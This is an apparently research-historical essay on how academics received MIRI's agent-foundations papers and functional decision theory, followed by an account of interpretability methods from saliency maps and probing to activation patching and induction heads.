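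The two external reviewers of "Asymptotic Convergence" disagreed about how difficult its results were and how much related work existed. One thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in "a day or two". The other estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof, and found gaps in the proof of the main theorem. This second reviewer also listed earlier work on delayed feedback, some of which the paper had missed or misdescribed, while the first knew of no other paper on unbounded delays. Online learning is an established part of machine learning theory, so a shortage of qualified readers is a less likely explanation for this disagreement than it would be for the HOL paper.

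These reviewers understood the mathematics well enough to find mistakes in it, but had more difficulty understanding MIRI's reasons for doing it. The adviser on "Inductive Coherence" gave no answer when asked how MIRI thought the paper related to AI risk, and noted that neither the paper nor MIRI's blog post explained this. The adviser on "Asymptotic Convergence" had to speculate about MIRI's reasons. After talking to other reviewers, this adviser described a further link to safety that had not been apparent at first, so at least some of the missing motivation could be explained in conversation.

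### A graduate student's output and a $500,000 grant

Open Philanthropy also asked its advisers how much research the five results represented in total, and summarised their answer as what one might expect from an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student in one to three years. The advisers stressed "unsupervised" because they thought a supervised student would get substantially more done. The comparison is unfavourable to an organisation then spending about $2 million a year, but the selection favoured work by new staff and included one result that most of the advisers had not reviewed.

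The advisers generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy turned down the larger grant and recommended $500,000, despite what it called strong reservations about the research.

Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for the grant. Its own judgment might be wrong, and Christiano, who had thought about these questions longer than the other advisers, was also the most optimistic about MIRI's work. MIRI had written about how to give AI the right values as early as 2001, when few others did. A grant might bring more technical people into the area, and it would compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. But Open Philanthropy also complained that MIRI had little contact with academia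 and almost no hands-on experience of machine learning. It believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI risk.

### Soares's reply

Soares accepted much of the criticism. He agreed that the HOL paper lacked a case study, and said Kumar was leading a follow-up project that had gone slowly because the HOL software needed work. He also agreed that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. MIRI used logic because it was the simplest setting for studying reasoners that cannot deduce everything, and because rules of thumb that approximate an unworkable method will probably not work either. One adviser had suggested easier ways around Gödel's theorem, such as giving a system a large but finite amount of trust in its successors. Soares replied that this would treat a symptom, while MIRI was using the symptom to find out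 what was wrong with existing theories of reasoning.

He conceded that "Inductive Coherence" needed natural examples and supplied one from Peano arithmetic, which has infinitely many axioms. Some earlier methods treat these axioms as independent, which gives a probability of zero to their all being true. A reasoner using those methods therefore cannot suppose that the axioms of arithmetic hold. He counted a very slow algorithm as progress because the existing models of ideal reasoning could not run on any computer. He thought work like double Q-learning was worthwhile, but expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help.

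On "Asymptotic Convergence", Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications. He wrote that the notation was stranger than necessary because "we aren't natives to this subfield". But he rejected one reviewer's suggestion that a standard method, which gives more weight to forecasters with better records, would work. The paper had included an example to show why this method fails. Suppose that one toss of a fair coin settles the answers to a long run of questions, and that the forecasters learn the answers only when the run is over. If the toss comes up heads, the method then puts nearly all its weight on a forecaster who always predicts heads, although the next run is just as likely to be tails.

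Soares did not find either paper compelling on its own. One showed how to respect logical relations between statements, and the other showed how to learn statistical patterns in which statements turn out to be true. The simplest ways of doing these two things conflict, and the attempt to reconcile them had led to logical induction. Someone asked to assess only one of the papers would have had little chance of noticing this.

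He traced the remaining disagreement to how hard it would be to align a smarter-than-human system without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and to whether basic research could change which kind of AI comes first. He was more pessimistic than the advisers on the first question and more hopeful on the second. The choice of problems also rested on mathematical intuitions that he found very difficult to pass on.

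Soares had also sent Open Philanthropy forecasts before the reviews began.

| Paper | Soares's forecast for external reviews (good / "meh" / bad) | What the external reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 10% / 65% / 25% | New, difficult and very well written |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% / 60% / 20% | Probably correct, of doubtful significance |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 8% / 57% / 35% | Gaps in the proofs, little added to existing knowledge |
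| "Optimal Predictors" | 25% / 35% / 40% | Very mixed (internal and external reviews together) |

He foresaw the lukewarm reception of the two coherence and convergence papers, including the complaint that MIRI had ignored obvious simplifications, but not the doubts about the proofs. He had also expected most readers not to understand the HOL paper. MIRI had warned that reviewers with limited time would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If that were entirely true, nobody could judge the quality of the work from the reviews. The HOL review is some evidence against the warning, since a reader with the right training was impressed without a long conversation with MIRI.

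### Whether a lack of advocates counts against the work

In 2017, Dewey argued that the cool reception was evidence against highly reliable agent designs, the part of the agenda that produced the five results. He would have expected a reasonable number of AI researchers to recognise good basic science of AI, even in an unfamiliar style. They would also have had a practical reason to care if the work applied to systems like the existing ones. Yet few of them strongly advocated it. Dewey also knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone fix or design a real one, though two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work.

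He estimated a 20% or so chance that the work would significantly help people build aligned AI, assuming it reached maturity and others did relatively little alignment research. Accounting for other research, he lowered the estimate to about 10%. The main alternative he considered was training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, which seemed promising enough that agent foundations would add little. He still wanted some of the work to continue, since a 10% chance was worth having and other funders were likely to neglect this work.

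Dewey accepted that academics responded to MIRI's work as they did partly because MIRI worked outside academia and explained itself badly. But the reviewers had generally described the papers accurately, and some had praised the HOL paper, which he would not expect from people reacting to style or reputation. He was confident that the technical advisers, whom he knew well, based their opinions on technical knowledge and research taste, but only moderately confident that the external reviewers did. Other problems that MIRI had promoted, such as how to specify human values and how to build systems that accept correction, had meanwhile attracted academics, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

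The interest in MIRI's other problems is the best of these arguments, because MIRI had promoted those problems in the same style. The accuracy of the reviews is a weaker argument, because a reader can summarise a theorem correctly without seeing its purpose, and two of the advisers could not say with any confidence why MIRI cared about the papers they were reading. The argument from research taste relies on one of the things in dispute.

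Dewey was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a major advance in philosophy, mainly because a very small number of philosophers who had studied it seriously had told him so. Few other philosophers had taken it up, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication. He recognized a harder objection to his own argument, that the same explanation might apply to AI researchers' lack of interest in the rest of the agenda. He answered that he had no comparable endorsements of the rest from experts who had examined it closely. On this view, a lack of advocates is weak evidence, which endorsements from a few well-informed readers can outweigh.

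The same year, Open Philanthropy recommended a further $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, largely because a machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's research. It also worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement, since it had by then funded several other groups. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical of MIRI's research, but the new grant was worth $1.25 million a year, not far below the annual sum it had declined to give in 2016. Logical induction was readable to at least one leading machine learning researcher, but Open Philanthropy's difficulty in finding that person suggests there were few others.

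### Philosophers and functional decision theory

The decision theory Dewey admired was functional decision theory (FDT). MIRI's *New paper* (2017) introduced it as the work of Soares and Ben Levinstein, an academic decision theorist. Philosophers already had causal decision theory and its main rival, evidential decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would most like to learn it had taken. According to MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), under FDT an agent chooses the output of its decision algorithm that has the best effects across all instances of that algorithm. These instances include copies of the agent and a predictor's model of it.

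The title "Cheating Death in Damascus" refers to a standard puzzle. Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow, at a place already written in a reliable book. The man can stay and enjoy his last evening, or exhaust himself by fleeing to Aleppo. Causal decision theory gives no stable advice, because the surer he is that he will stay, the better fleeing looks, and vice versa. Functional decision theory (FDT) advises him to stay, because if his decision algorithm had led him to flee, the book would have listed Aleppo.

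Levinstein and Soares (2020) appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy*, but a longer statement of the theory, Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), was less successful. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed it for a journal and recommended heavy revision and resubmission, but the editors rejected it because it had already gone through one round of revision. In 2018, Schwarz took the unusual step of publishing his objections, in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

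Schwarz separated his reasons for rejecting functional decision theory (FDT) from his reasons for not accepting the paper. In one of his cases against the theory, a man can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Under FDT, he should refuse, because blackmailers who can predict refusals tend to leave people who would refuse alone. Schwarz called this advice insane, since the man is already being blackmailed. In another case, a person knows that having children would make them miserable, and believes that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, this person would probably never have been born, so under FDT they should have children. A follower of causal decision theory would have a better life. Schwarz conceded that he could not prove his verdict on blackmail from neutral premises.

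His complaints about the paper were more ordinary. He thought it made a significant point but was unclear, dealt poorly with earlier literature and did not support its main claims. It omitted similar proposals by the philosophers David Gauthier and Justin Fisher, and its claim that FDT agents "outperform" others depended on how one measured success. It also relied on logical counterfactuals, the impossible suppositions from the 2014 agenda, without explaining how to reason about them. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false supposition, so falsely supposing that FDT recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem would imply both that the closed box is empty and that it contains a million dollars.

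Schwarz denied that the authors' position outside academia had caused the rejection, and pointed out that leading philosophy journals accept under 5% of submissions. His account partly supports Dewey, because unclear writing and missing references are failures of communication. These failures also seem fixable, since a leading journal accepted a paper on the same theory that had an academic co-author. But better writing would not have removed his disagreement with the theory. When a reader objected that a perfect predictor would never blackmail a follower of FDT, Schwarz replied that he had meant a reliable but fallible one, and neither persuaded the other.

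The philosopher William MacAskill also rejected the theory in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), an informal note meant to clarify why academic decision theorists and MIRI's circle disagreed. He asked readers to take the critique as a sign of respect. A later forum post, *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, describes the debate as an impasse between deeply held intuitions.

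Some philosophers have nevertheless built on the theory. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), Alexander Kocurek argued that the problem of impossible suppositions is narrower than Schwarz and others had thought. Most people don't know exactly which algorithm they follow, so they can suppose that they follow a different one without supposing anything impossible. The problem arises for an agent certain of its own algorithm, such as an AI that can read its source code, and Kocurek thinks existing theories of impossible suppositions can handle even this case. He is a causal decision theorist and disagrees with FDT's verdicts. The theory is therefore fairly legible to philosophers, who can understand and improve it even if they think it is mistaken, though few of them advocate it.

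### What conference authors liked to read

Unlike these reviews, a small pilot study, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* (2022), sampled ordinary machine learning researchers. Vael Gates and Collin Burns had about 28 randomly selected authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR 2021 rate eight introductory essays and talks on AI safety. They scored each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

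Participants preferred technical material by machine learning researchers. Steinhardt's blog series "More Is Different for AI" ranked first, followed by Gates's own talk on what AI researchers think about risk and an essay by the language researcher Sam Bowman. An essay by Ajeya Cotra and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith ranked last. In written comments, participants objected to philosophical approaches, speculation and a focus on existential risk, and asked for empirical evidence.

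None of the eight items was about agent foundations, so the study is only indirect evidence of how academics view it. The participants also read everything in a set order, and earlier items may have influenced their views of later ones. In the LessWrong discussion of *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, one reader pointed out that Steinhardt's series barely mentions alignment, so it may have won because it made fewer claims that people could dispute. Another suspected that participants were responding to the authors' standing in the field, and Gates agreed that this probably mattered. Still, the participants' complaints resemble those of the 2016 reviewers, who also wanted realistic settings and practical results. Cotra's essay ranked low even though its subject, the dangers of modern deep learning, was familiar to the participants.

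## Explainability, probing and NLP analysis become conference subjects, 2013 to 2020

The conference authors in Gates and Burns's pilot study asked for empirical evidence. Academics who study trained networks had been producing it for years, for reasons of their own. Computer vision researchers wanted to know which parts of an image led a network to its answer. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) wanted to know what networks had learned about grammar and meaning, and later which internal components produced a given output. In each case, researchers soon showed that popular methods could mislead, and proposed a better test. Researchers working on interpretability for alignment later reused much of this work, sometimes under new names.

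### Saliency maps and the edge detector

Explainability covers methods that explain individual predictions, for example by marking the input features that mattered most. An image classifier scores each class, such as "dog", and picks the one with the highest score. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) ranked the pixels of an image by how strongly a class's score responds to each one.

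They started from a classifier that multiplies each pixel's brightness by a fixed weight and adds up the results. There, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far more complicated, but for very small changes to an image it behaves roughly like such a sum. The weights of this approximate sum are the gradient, and the saliency of pixel x is

|∂S/∂x|,

the amount by which the class score S changes per unit of change in x, ignoring the sign. Suppose that brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the "dog" score by 0.03, and brightening another by the same amount raises it by 0.001. Their saliencies are 3 and 0.1, so the first pixel stands out on the map and the second hardly shows. A single backward pass through the network gives the values for all pixels. Researchers use the same kind of calculation to train networks, so the method asked little of a machine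 learning reader.

Simonyan and colleagues expected the high-saliency pixels to lie on the object itself. They tested this by using the maps to locate objects in a 2013 image-recognition competition, and had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. That was respectable for a network trained on pictures labelled with the object's name but not its location. The result is weaker evidence that the maps explain the network's decisions, because a program can outline an object without using the network.

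*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps researchers were using to explain networks. Adebayo and colleagues then devised two tests. In the first, they replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, working from the output layer down, and redrew the map after each step. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network to memorise them. It got over 95% of the training images right but did no better than guessing on new ones. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

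The plain gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to highlight broad regions of the image. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while passing the gradient back through the network, produced almost the same map no matter how many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Combining the two methods, GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation, also failed. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the tested methods fully passed.

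Some of the other methods gave mixed results. In one example, the outline of a bird stayed visible on the map after several blocks of the network had been randomized, but the signs, which separate evidence for the class from evidence against it, were no longer related to the original ones. These methods multiply the gradient by the image, so the image shows through regardless of the gradient. A researcher who judged the maps by eye could easily have mistaken them for real explanations.

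Passing the tests is only a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on a network's weights and still misrepresent what they do. But anyone with a trained network could run the tests, and people who disagreed about what an explanation is, or about a method's purpose, could still see when the method failed. The 2016 reviewers of "Inductive Coherence" had no comparable way to test MIRI's choice of properties.

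### Probes and control tasks

In 2020, machine learning conferences still focused more on images than on language. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite an analysis showing that over three times as many ICML papers that year referred to the main computer vision conference as to any of the NLP conferences. Language researchers sometimes borrowed saliency maps but mainly developed their own methods.

Older language systems relied on concepts such as parts of speech, which their designers supplied as features. Neural networks were not given these features, so much of the research that Belinkov and Glass (2018) surveyed in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* tested whether the networks had learned the concepts anyway.

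The usual tool was a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. To look for parts of speech, a researcher runs sentences through a language model and saves the list of numbers that one layer produces for each word. The researcher trains the probe to predict each word's part of speech from those numbers alone, then tests it on new sentences. The language model does not change. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers for each possible answer and picks the highest. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe is a small neural network and can learn more complicated rules.

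Even an accurate probe does not show that the layer represents parts of speech, because the probe is also trained and may have learned the task itself. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) describes an early warning from Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman, who found that probes could be quite accurate even on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned no grammar, but its activations still contain information about the word it has just read and the words nearby, and the probe can learn to predict parts of speech from that.

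Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They took the 45 tags of a standard part-of-speech dataset and assigned one at random to every distinct word. "Cat" might count as an adverb in every sentence, and "quickly" as a plural noun. No knowledge of English helps with this control task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They defined selectivity as

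selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The table gives their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP was the most accurate probe by a small margin, but it learned the meaningless tags nearly as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. Shrinking it to 10 hidden units lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points and made it much more selective. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help. The large MLP also made some odd mistakes, such as often tagging "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, perhaps because it had combined the final "s"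 with signs that the word was part of a name.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes for part of speech were more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The second layer's accuracy was barely above the 96.3% for an untrained baseline network, but that network's selectivity was only 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which is often enough to guess the part of speech. A probe on the second layer can rely less on this shortcut, so more of its accuracy must come from what the network has learned.

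Control tasks have drawn criticism too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new probing method that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random tags comes from the probe alone. A layer that identifies each word already holds much of what a probe needs to look up the word's tag, so low selectivity may partly reflect the layer.

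Researchers still use control tasks on much larger models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents them as a baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to models that reason in writing before they answer. In these models, a probe could do well just by detecting how far into the reasoning an activation occurs. The control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled among activations from the same position, and all 50 main probes outperformed them.

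### Swapping activations to find causes

Even a highly selective probe can't show whether the network uses the information. A layer might represent a word's part of speech even though no later layer uses it. To test this, researchers began changing activations and observing the effect on the output.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) took its method from causal statistics. Suppose a drug gives some patients headaches, and they take aspirin, which also affects their health. The drug then affects their health both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin. Vig and colleagues treated parts of a network like the aspirin and measured how much of an input's effect on the output passed through each part.

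They studied gender bias in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was about 13.1. To measure the indirect effect of one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the sentence but set the neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man". If the ratio rises, the neuron carries some of the information about gender that determines the pronoun.

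Vig and colleagues did the same with attention heads, using sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and changing "she" to "he". In a small version of GPT-2, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as intervening on all of them. They saw no such concentration in a network with random weights, so training had produced it.

In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) used swaps to test whether BERT, a language model from Google, followed a specific algorithm after training on examples of inference with and without "not". For example, if three children are not holding plants, it follows that they are not holding flowers. Without "not", the inference runs the other way, from flowers to plants. The algorithm is simple and gets all such cases right by working out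 which of the two words is more general and reversing the answer if the sentence contains "not".

The researchers first tried probes with control tasks. The probes recovered the relation between the two words from 34 of the 36 internal locations examined, with high accuracy and selectivity. These results fit several accounts of where BERT stored the relation and could not show where BERT used it. The researchers then chose one promising location, copied the activations there from one example into another, and checked whether BERT's answer changed exactly when the procedure implied that it should. They did this for every pair among 2,678 examples, about 7 million swaps.

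BERT's answers matched the procedure throughout four groups of examples, the largest with 98 members. If the swaps had random effects, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 members would be below one in 100 million. The groups cover a small part of the data, which is why the title includes the word "partially". BERT may also follow the procedure elsewhere, since the researchers tested all pairs at only one location and did not search exhaustively for groups.

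This technique has had many names, including interchange intervention, causal tracing and, most commonly now, activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe a standard version with three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it reads "The Colosseum is in".
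3. In the patched run, it reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run.

After each run, the researcher records how strongly the model favours "Paris" over "Rome". The usual measure is the difference between the two words' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The normalised effect of the component is

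(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The effect is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so restoring this one component closes half the gap. An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The value can fall outside this range, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes. If the patched difference were −3, the effect would be about −0.17, and the patch would have pushed the model further towards "Rome". Neither of the 2020 papers used this formula. Vig and colleagues divided the new ratio of pronouns by the old one and subtracted 1, while Geiger and colleagues only checked which answer BERT gave.

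*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. If two components do the same job, restoring either one may be enough, but corrupting only one may change nothing, so a researcher who tried only the second kind of swap could miss both.

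Zhang and Nanda also found that results depend on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Some earlier studies had added random noise to the model's representation of "The Eiffel Tower" instead of substituting another landmark. In a test of factual recall, noise made the most important layers stand out two to five times as strongly as substitution did. In another task, the two methods picked out different attention heads. They recommend substitution because noise may put the network into states that it never enters on ordinary text, where its behaviour may not be informative. Patching gives better evidence about causes than probing does, but a reviewer still has to ask how the researchers chose their prompts and their measure.

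### A workshop in 2018 and a track in 2020

Many researchers who did this kind of work on language models struggled at first to find an audience, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. The main machine learning conferences did accept some work of this kind. Hewitt and Liang cite a study from ICLR 2017 that probed sentence representations, and one from NeurIPS 2017 on the internal representations of a speech recogniser. But the subject had no regular meeting until October 2018, when Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen organised the first BlackboxNLP workshop at EMNLP. EMNLP is one of the two leading NLP conferences, along with ACL, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

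The workshop received 75 submissions, and more than 600 people signed up. Alishahi and colleagues list four names then in use for what is now usually called probing, so the vocabulary was not yet settled. The best paper, by Mario Giulianelli and colleagues, already combined a probe with an intervention. They trained a probe to detect whether a language model was tracking a singular or a plural subject. When the probe was wrong, they shifted the model's activations in the direction that would have corrected the probe, and the model's predictions improved. This suggested that the model was using the information the probe had found.

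ACL gave the subject its own track at the main conference in 2020. In ACL's *2020Q1 Reports* (2020), the organisers explain that understanding the best models was becoming critical as researchers pushed for higher performance. ACL 2020's *General Conference Statistics* (2020) record 95 submissions to the track and 29 acceptances (30.5%). The rate for the whole conference was 25.2%, or 22.7% if papers that were withdrawn or never reached review are included. At 25.2%, the track would have had about 24 accepted papers, and a difference of five could easily be luck. Reviewers probably treated interpretability at least as well as other subjects.

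ACL introduced another track the same year, for theory and formalism, a subject with little presence at earlier meetings. It accepted 5 of 12 submissions, the highest rate of any track. Its reviewers were evidently willing to accept theoretical work, but few people submitted any. The interpretability track, by contrast, served a community that had filled a workshop two years earlier.

ACL and EMNLP together published 160 papers on interpretability and analysis in 2023, up from 90 in 2020. This 78% rise was the largest for any track that existed throughout the period, according to *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024). *From Insights to Actions* defines the subject broadly, as work that seeks a deeper understanding of NLP systems' behavior or inner workings, so its count includes studies that don't involve examining a network's activations.

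### Whether other researchers used the work

Critics had said that interpretability researchers published a great deal but had little influence outside their subfield, mainly because their work seldom yielded guidance on building better models. To examine this criticism, Mosbach and colleagues collected every paper from ACL and EMNLP between 2018 and 2023, along with the papers they cited and the papers that cited them, 185,384 in total. They also surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

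Citations show that researchers outside interpretability read the work. Most citations of interpretability papers came from papers on other subjects, although this finding relies partly on a classifier that predicted each paper's subject from its title and abstract. A randomly chosen interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen machine translation paper from the same year. Among respondents who did not work on interpretability, 60% said it gave them research ideas.

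How much the work changed what people built is less clear. Mosbach and colleagues found that, of 456 papers from outside the subfield that drew heavily on one of its ten most-cited papers, over 33% proposed new methods. But 28 of the 50 most-cited papers outside the subfield did not draw heavily on any interpretability paper. In the survey, 72% of respondents called interpretability very important for research on bias, while 31% called it unimportant for the engineering of large language models.

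Of the 138 respondents, 133 thought interpretability was important. Most agreed that NLP would have progressed more slowly over the previous five years without its findings, but not that progress would have been impossible. Respondents who worked on interpretability, read more about it than about other topics, or often used its concepts rated its effect on progress lower than others did.

Mosbach and colleagues offer two explanations. Insiders may judge the work more accurately because they know it better, or they may have the average paper in mind while outsiders think of the few famous ones that reach them. Both seem plausible, and the survey cannot distinguish between them. Either way, outsiders' opinion of a subfield is an unreliable guide to its value, even when they can easily read its papers. When respondents said what was missing, a quarter of the answers mentioned a unified understanding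 or a view of the big picture, and 10% mentioned agreement on which methods to trust.

The survey probably attracted people who were already interested in the subject. PhD students made up 41% of respondents, and only five respondents were full professors. Some respondents valued interpretability as science and rejected the premise that it should have to improve models. The citation data start from two NLP conferences and leave out interpretability papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and the blog posts where much of the mechanistic work appeared.

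## Mechanistic interpretability starts outside academia and joins its conferences, 2020 to 2024

Many of those blog posts followed from a series of articles that Chris Olah and others at the AI company OpenAI began in March 2020. Olah had reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy in 2016 as one of its technical advisers. He coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from saliency maps, which many researchers had come to distrust. Shortly before Olah left Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, a senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Saphra and Wiegreffe report that saliency maps had led this colleague to dismiss the whole subject, and that Olah wanted a name that would persuade such people to reconsider.

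### Circuits in an image classifier

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. They use "feature" to mean a property of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear, that makes a neuron or a combination of neurons respond. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them.

Their simplest example is a group of neurons in an early layer that detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to curves in a particular orientation. These neurons get input from cruder curve detectors in the layer before. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each earlier detector to each later one, with one weight for each relative position. When the two detect the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form the shape of the curve, so the later detector responds most when the earlier one is active all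 along that shape. Connections from detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights, so curves in that orientation suppress the later detector.

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. For example, they rotated images and found that one neuron stopped activating as the neuron for the next orientation started. They also set the weights by hand, following their account of the circuit, and got detectors that behaved much like the originals.

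Other neurons were harder to explain. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The researchers called such neurons polysemantic and considered them a major obstacle. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, that one connection could stand for 25 relations. The network also seemed to create some of these neurons out of cleaner ones. It had a neuron for cars, but the next layer spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suspected that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons.

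In 2020, interpretability researchers had no agreed way to evaluate such findings. Those with a background in deep learning wanted a benchmark, and those who studied how people use computers wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues instead proposed following natural science and making claims that an experiment could refute. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. But a claim about a circuit covers only a tiny part of the network. MIRI's researchers also lacked an agreed standard, but a critic of the curve circuit could at least run the network and check the claim.

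### How an induction head completes a pattern

In 2021, several of the researchers moved to Anthropic, another AI company, and shifted their work from image models to language models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared their aim to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. They started with very small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. These had at most two layers and consisted almost entirely of attention heads, whereas GPT-3, a large model of the time, has 96 layers and alternates attention with MLP layers. The researchers left out MLP layers because they had made little progress in understanding them. They called the omission a major weakness, since MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

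Their best-known discovery is the induction head. Suppose a model has read the sequence ABAB, where each letter stands for one token (a word or part of a word), and must predict the next token.

1. A head in the first layer copies information from each position to the one after it. The third position, which holds an A, now also carries the information that a B came before it.
2. At the fourth position, which holds the second B, a head in the second layer searches for earlier positions that had a B before them. It finds the third position.
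3. The same head copies the token from the third position, A, and raises the model's score for A as the next token.

The head in the second layer is the induction head. If the tokens are x₁, x₂ and so on, and the current position is i, the head attends to an earlier position j where xⱼ₋₁ = xᵢ, and makes xⱼ more likely as the next token. In ABAB, i is 4 and j is 3, because x₂ and x₄ are both B. A model with one layer of attention cannot do this, because the search in step 2 relies on information moved by an earlier layer.

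This rule should work for any tokens, even meaningless ones. Elhage and colleagues tested this by giving the model random sequences of tokens, with each sequence repeated three times, so that knowing which words usually go together would not help. The induction heads still attended to the right positions. A map of where the induction head attends would not have explained its behaviour, because it leaves out the head in the first layer.

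Olsson, Elhage and colleagues asked in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) whether induction heads also account for in-context learning, a model's improvement as it reads more of a text. They measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. Models with more than one layer acquired most of this ability abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and induction heads formed during the same period. When they changed the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, the abrupt gain in in-context learning shifted too.

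Olsson and colleagues removed attention heads more than 50,000 times across 34 models to see what each contributed. In small models this gave causal evidence. In large models the evidence was mostly correlational, and they acknowledged that something else might explain it. They published anyway, partly to establish a norm of reporting indirect evidence before it is conclusive. Because they published on their own website, they could set that norm without having to persuade conference reviewers to accept it.

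### Blogs, forums and private workshops

The OpenAI articles appeared in Distill, an online journal of interactive articles on machine learning, as a thread of invited pieces with commentary. The thread's own page, *Thread* by Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020), can change and gain authors over time. Readers could join the project through a Slack channel. Olah had already presented the ideas in a keynote at a 2019 visualisation meeting, and informally at a private workshop and at academic centres such as Mila in Montreal. Anthropic published its later articles on its own website, where it sometimes added comments and replications by other researchers. The article by Olsson and colleagues appeared on a preprint server six months after the web version.

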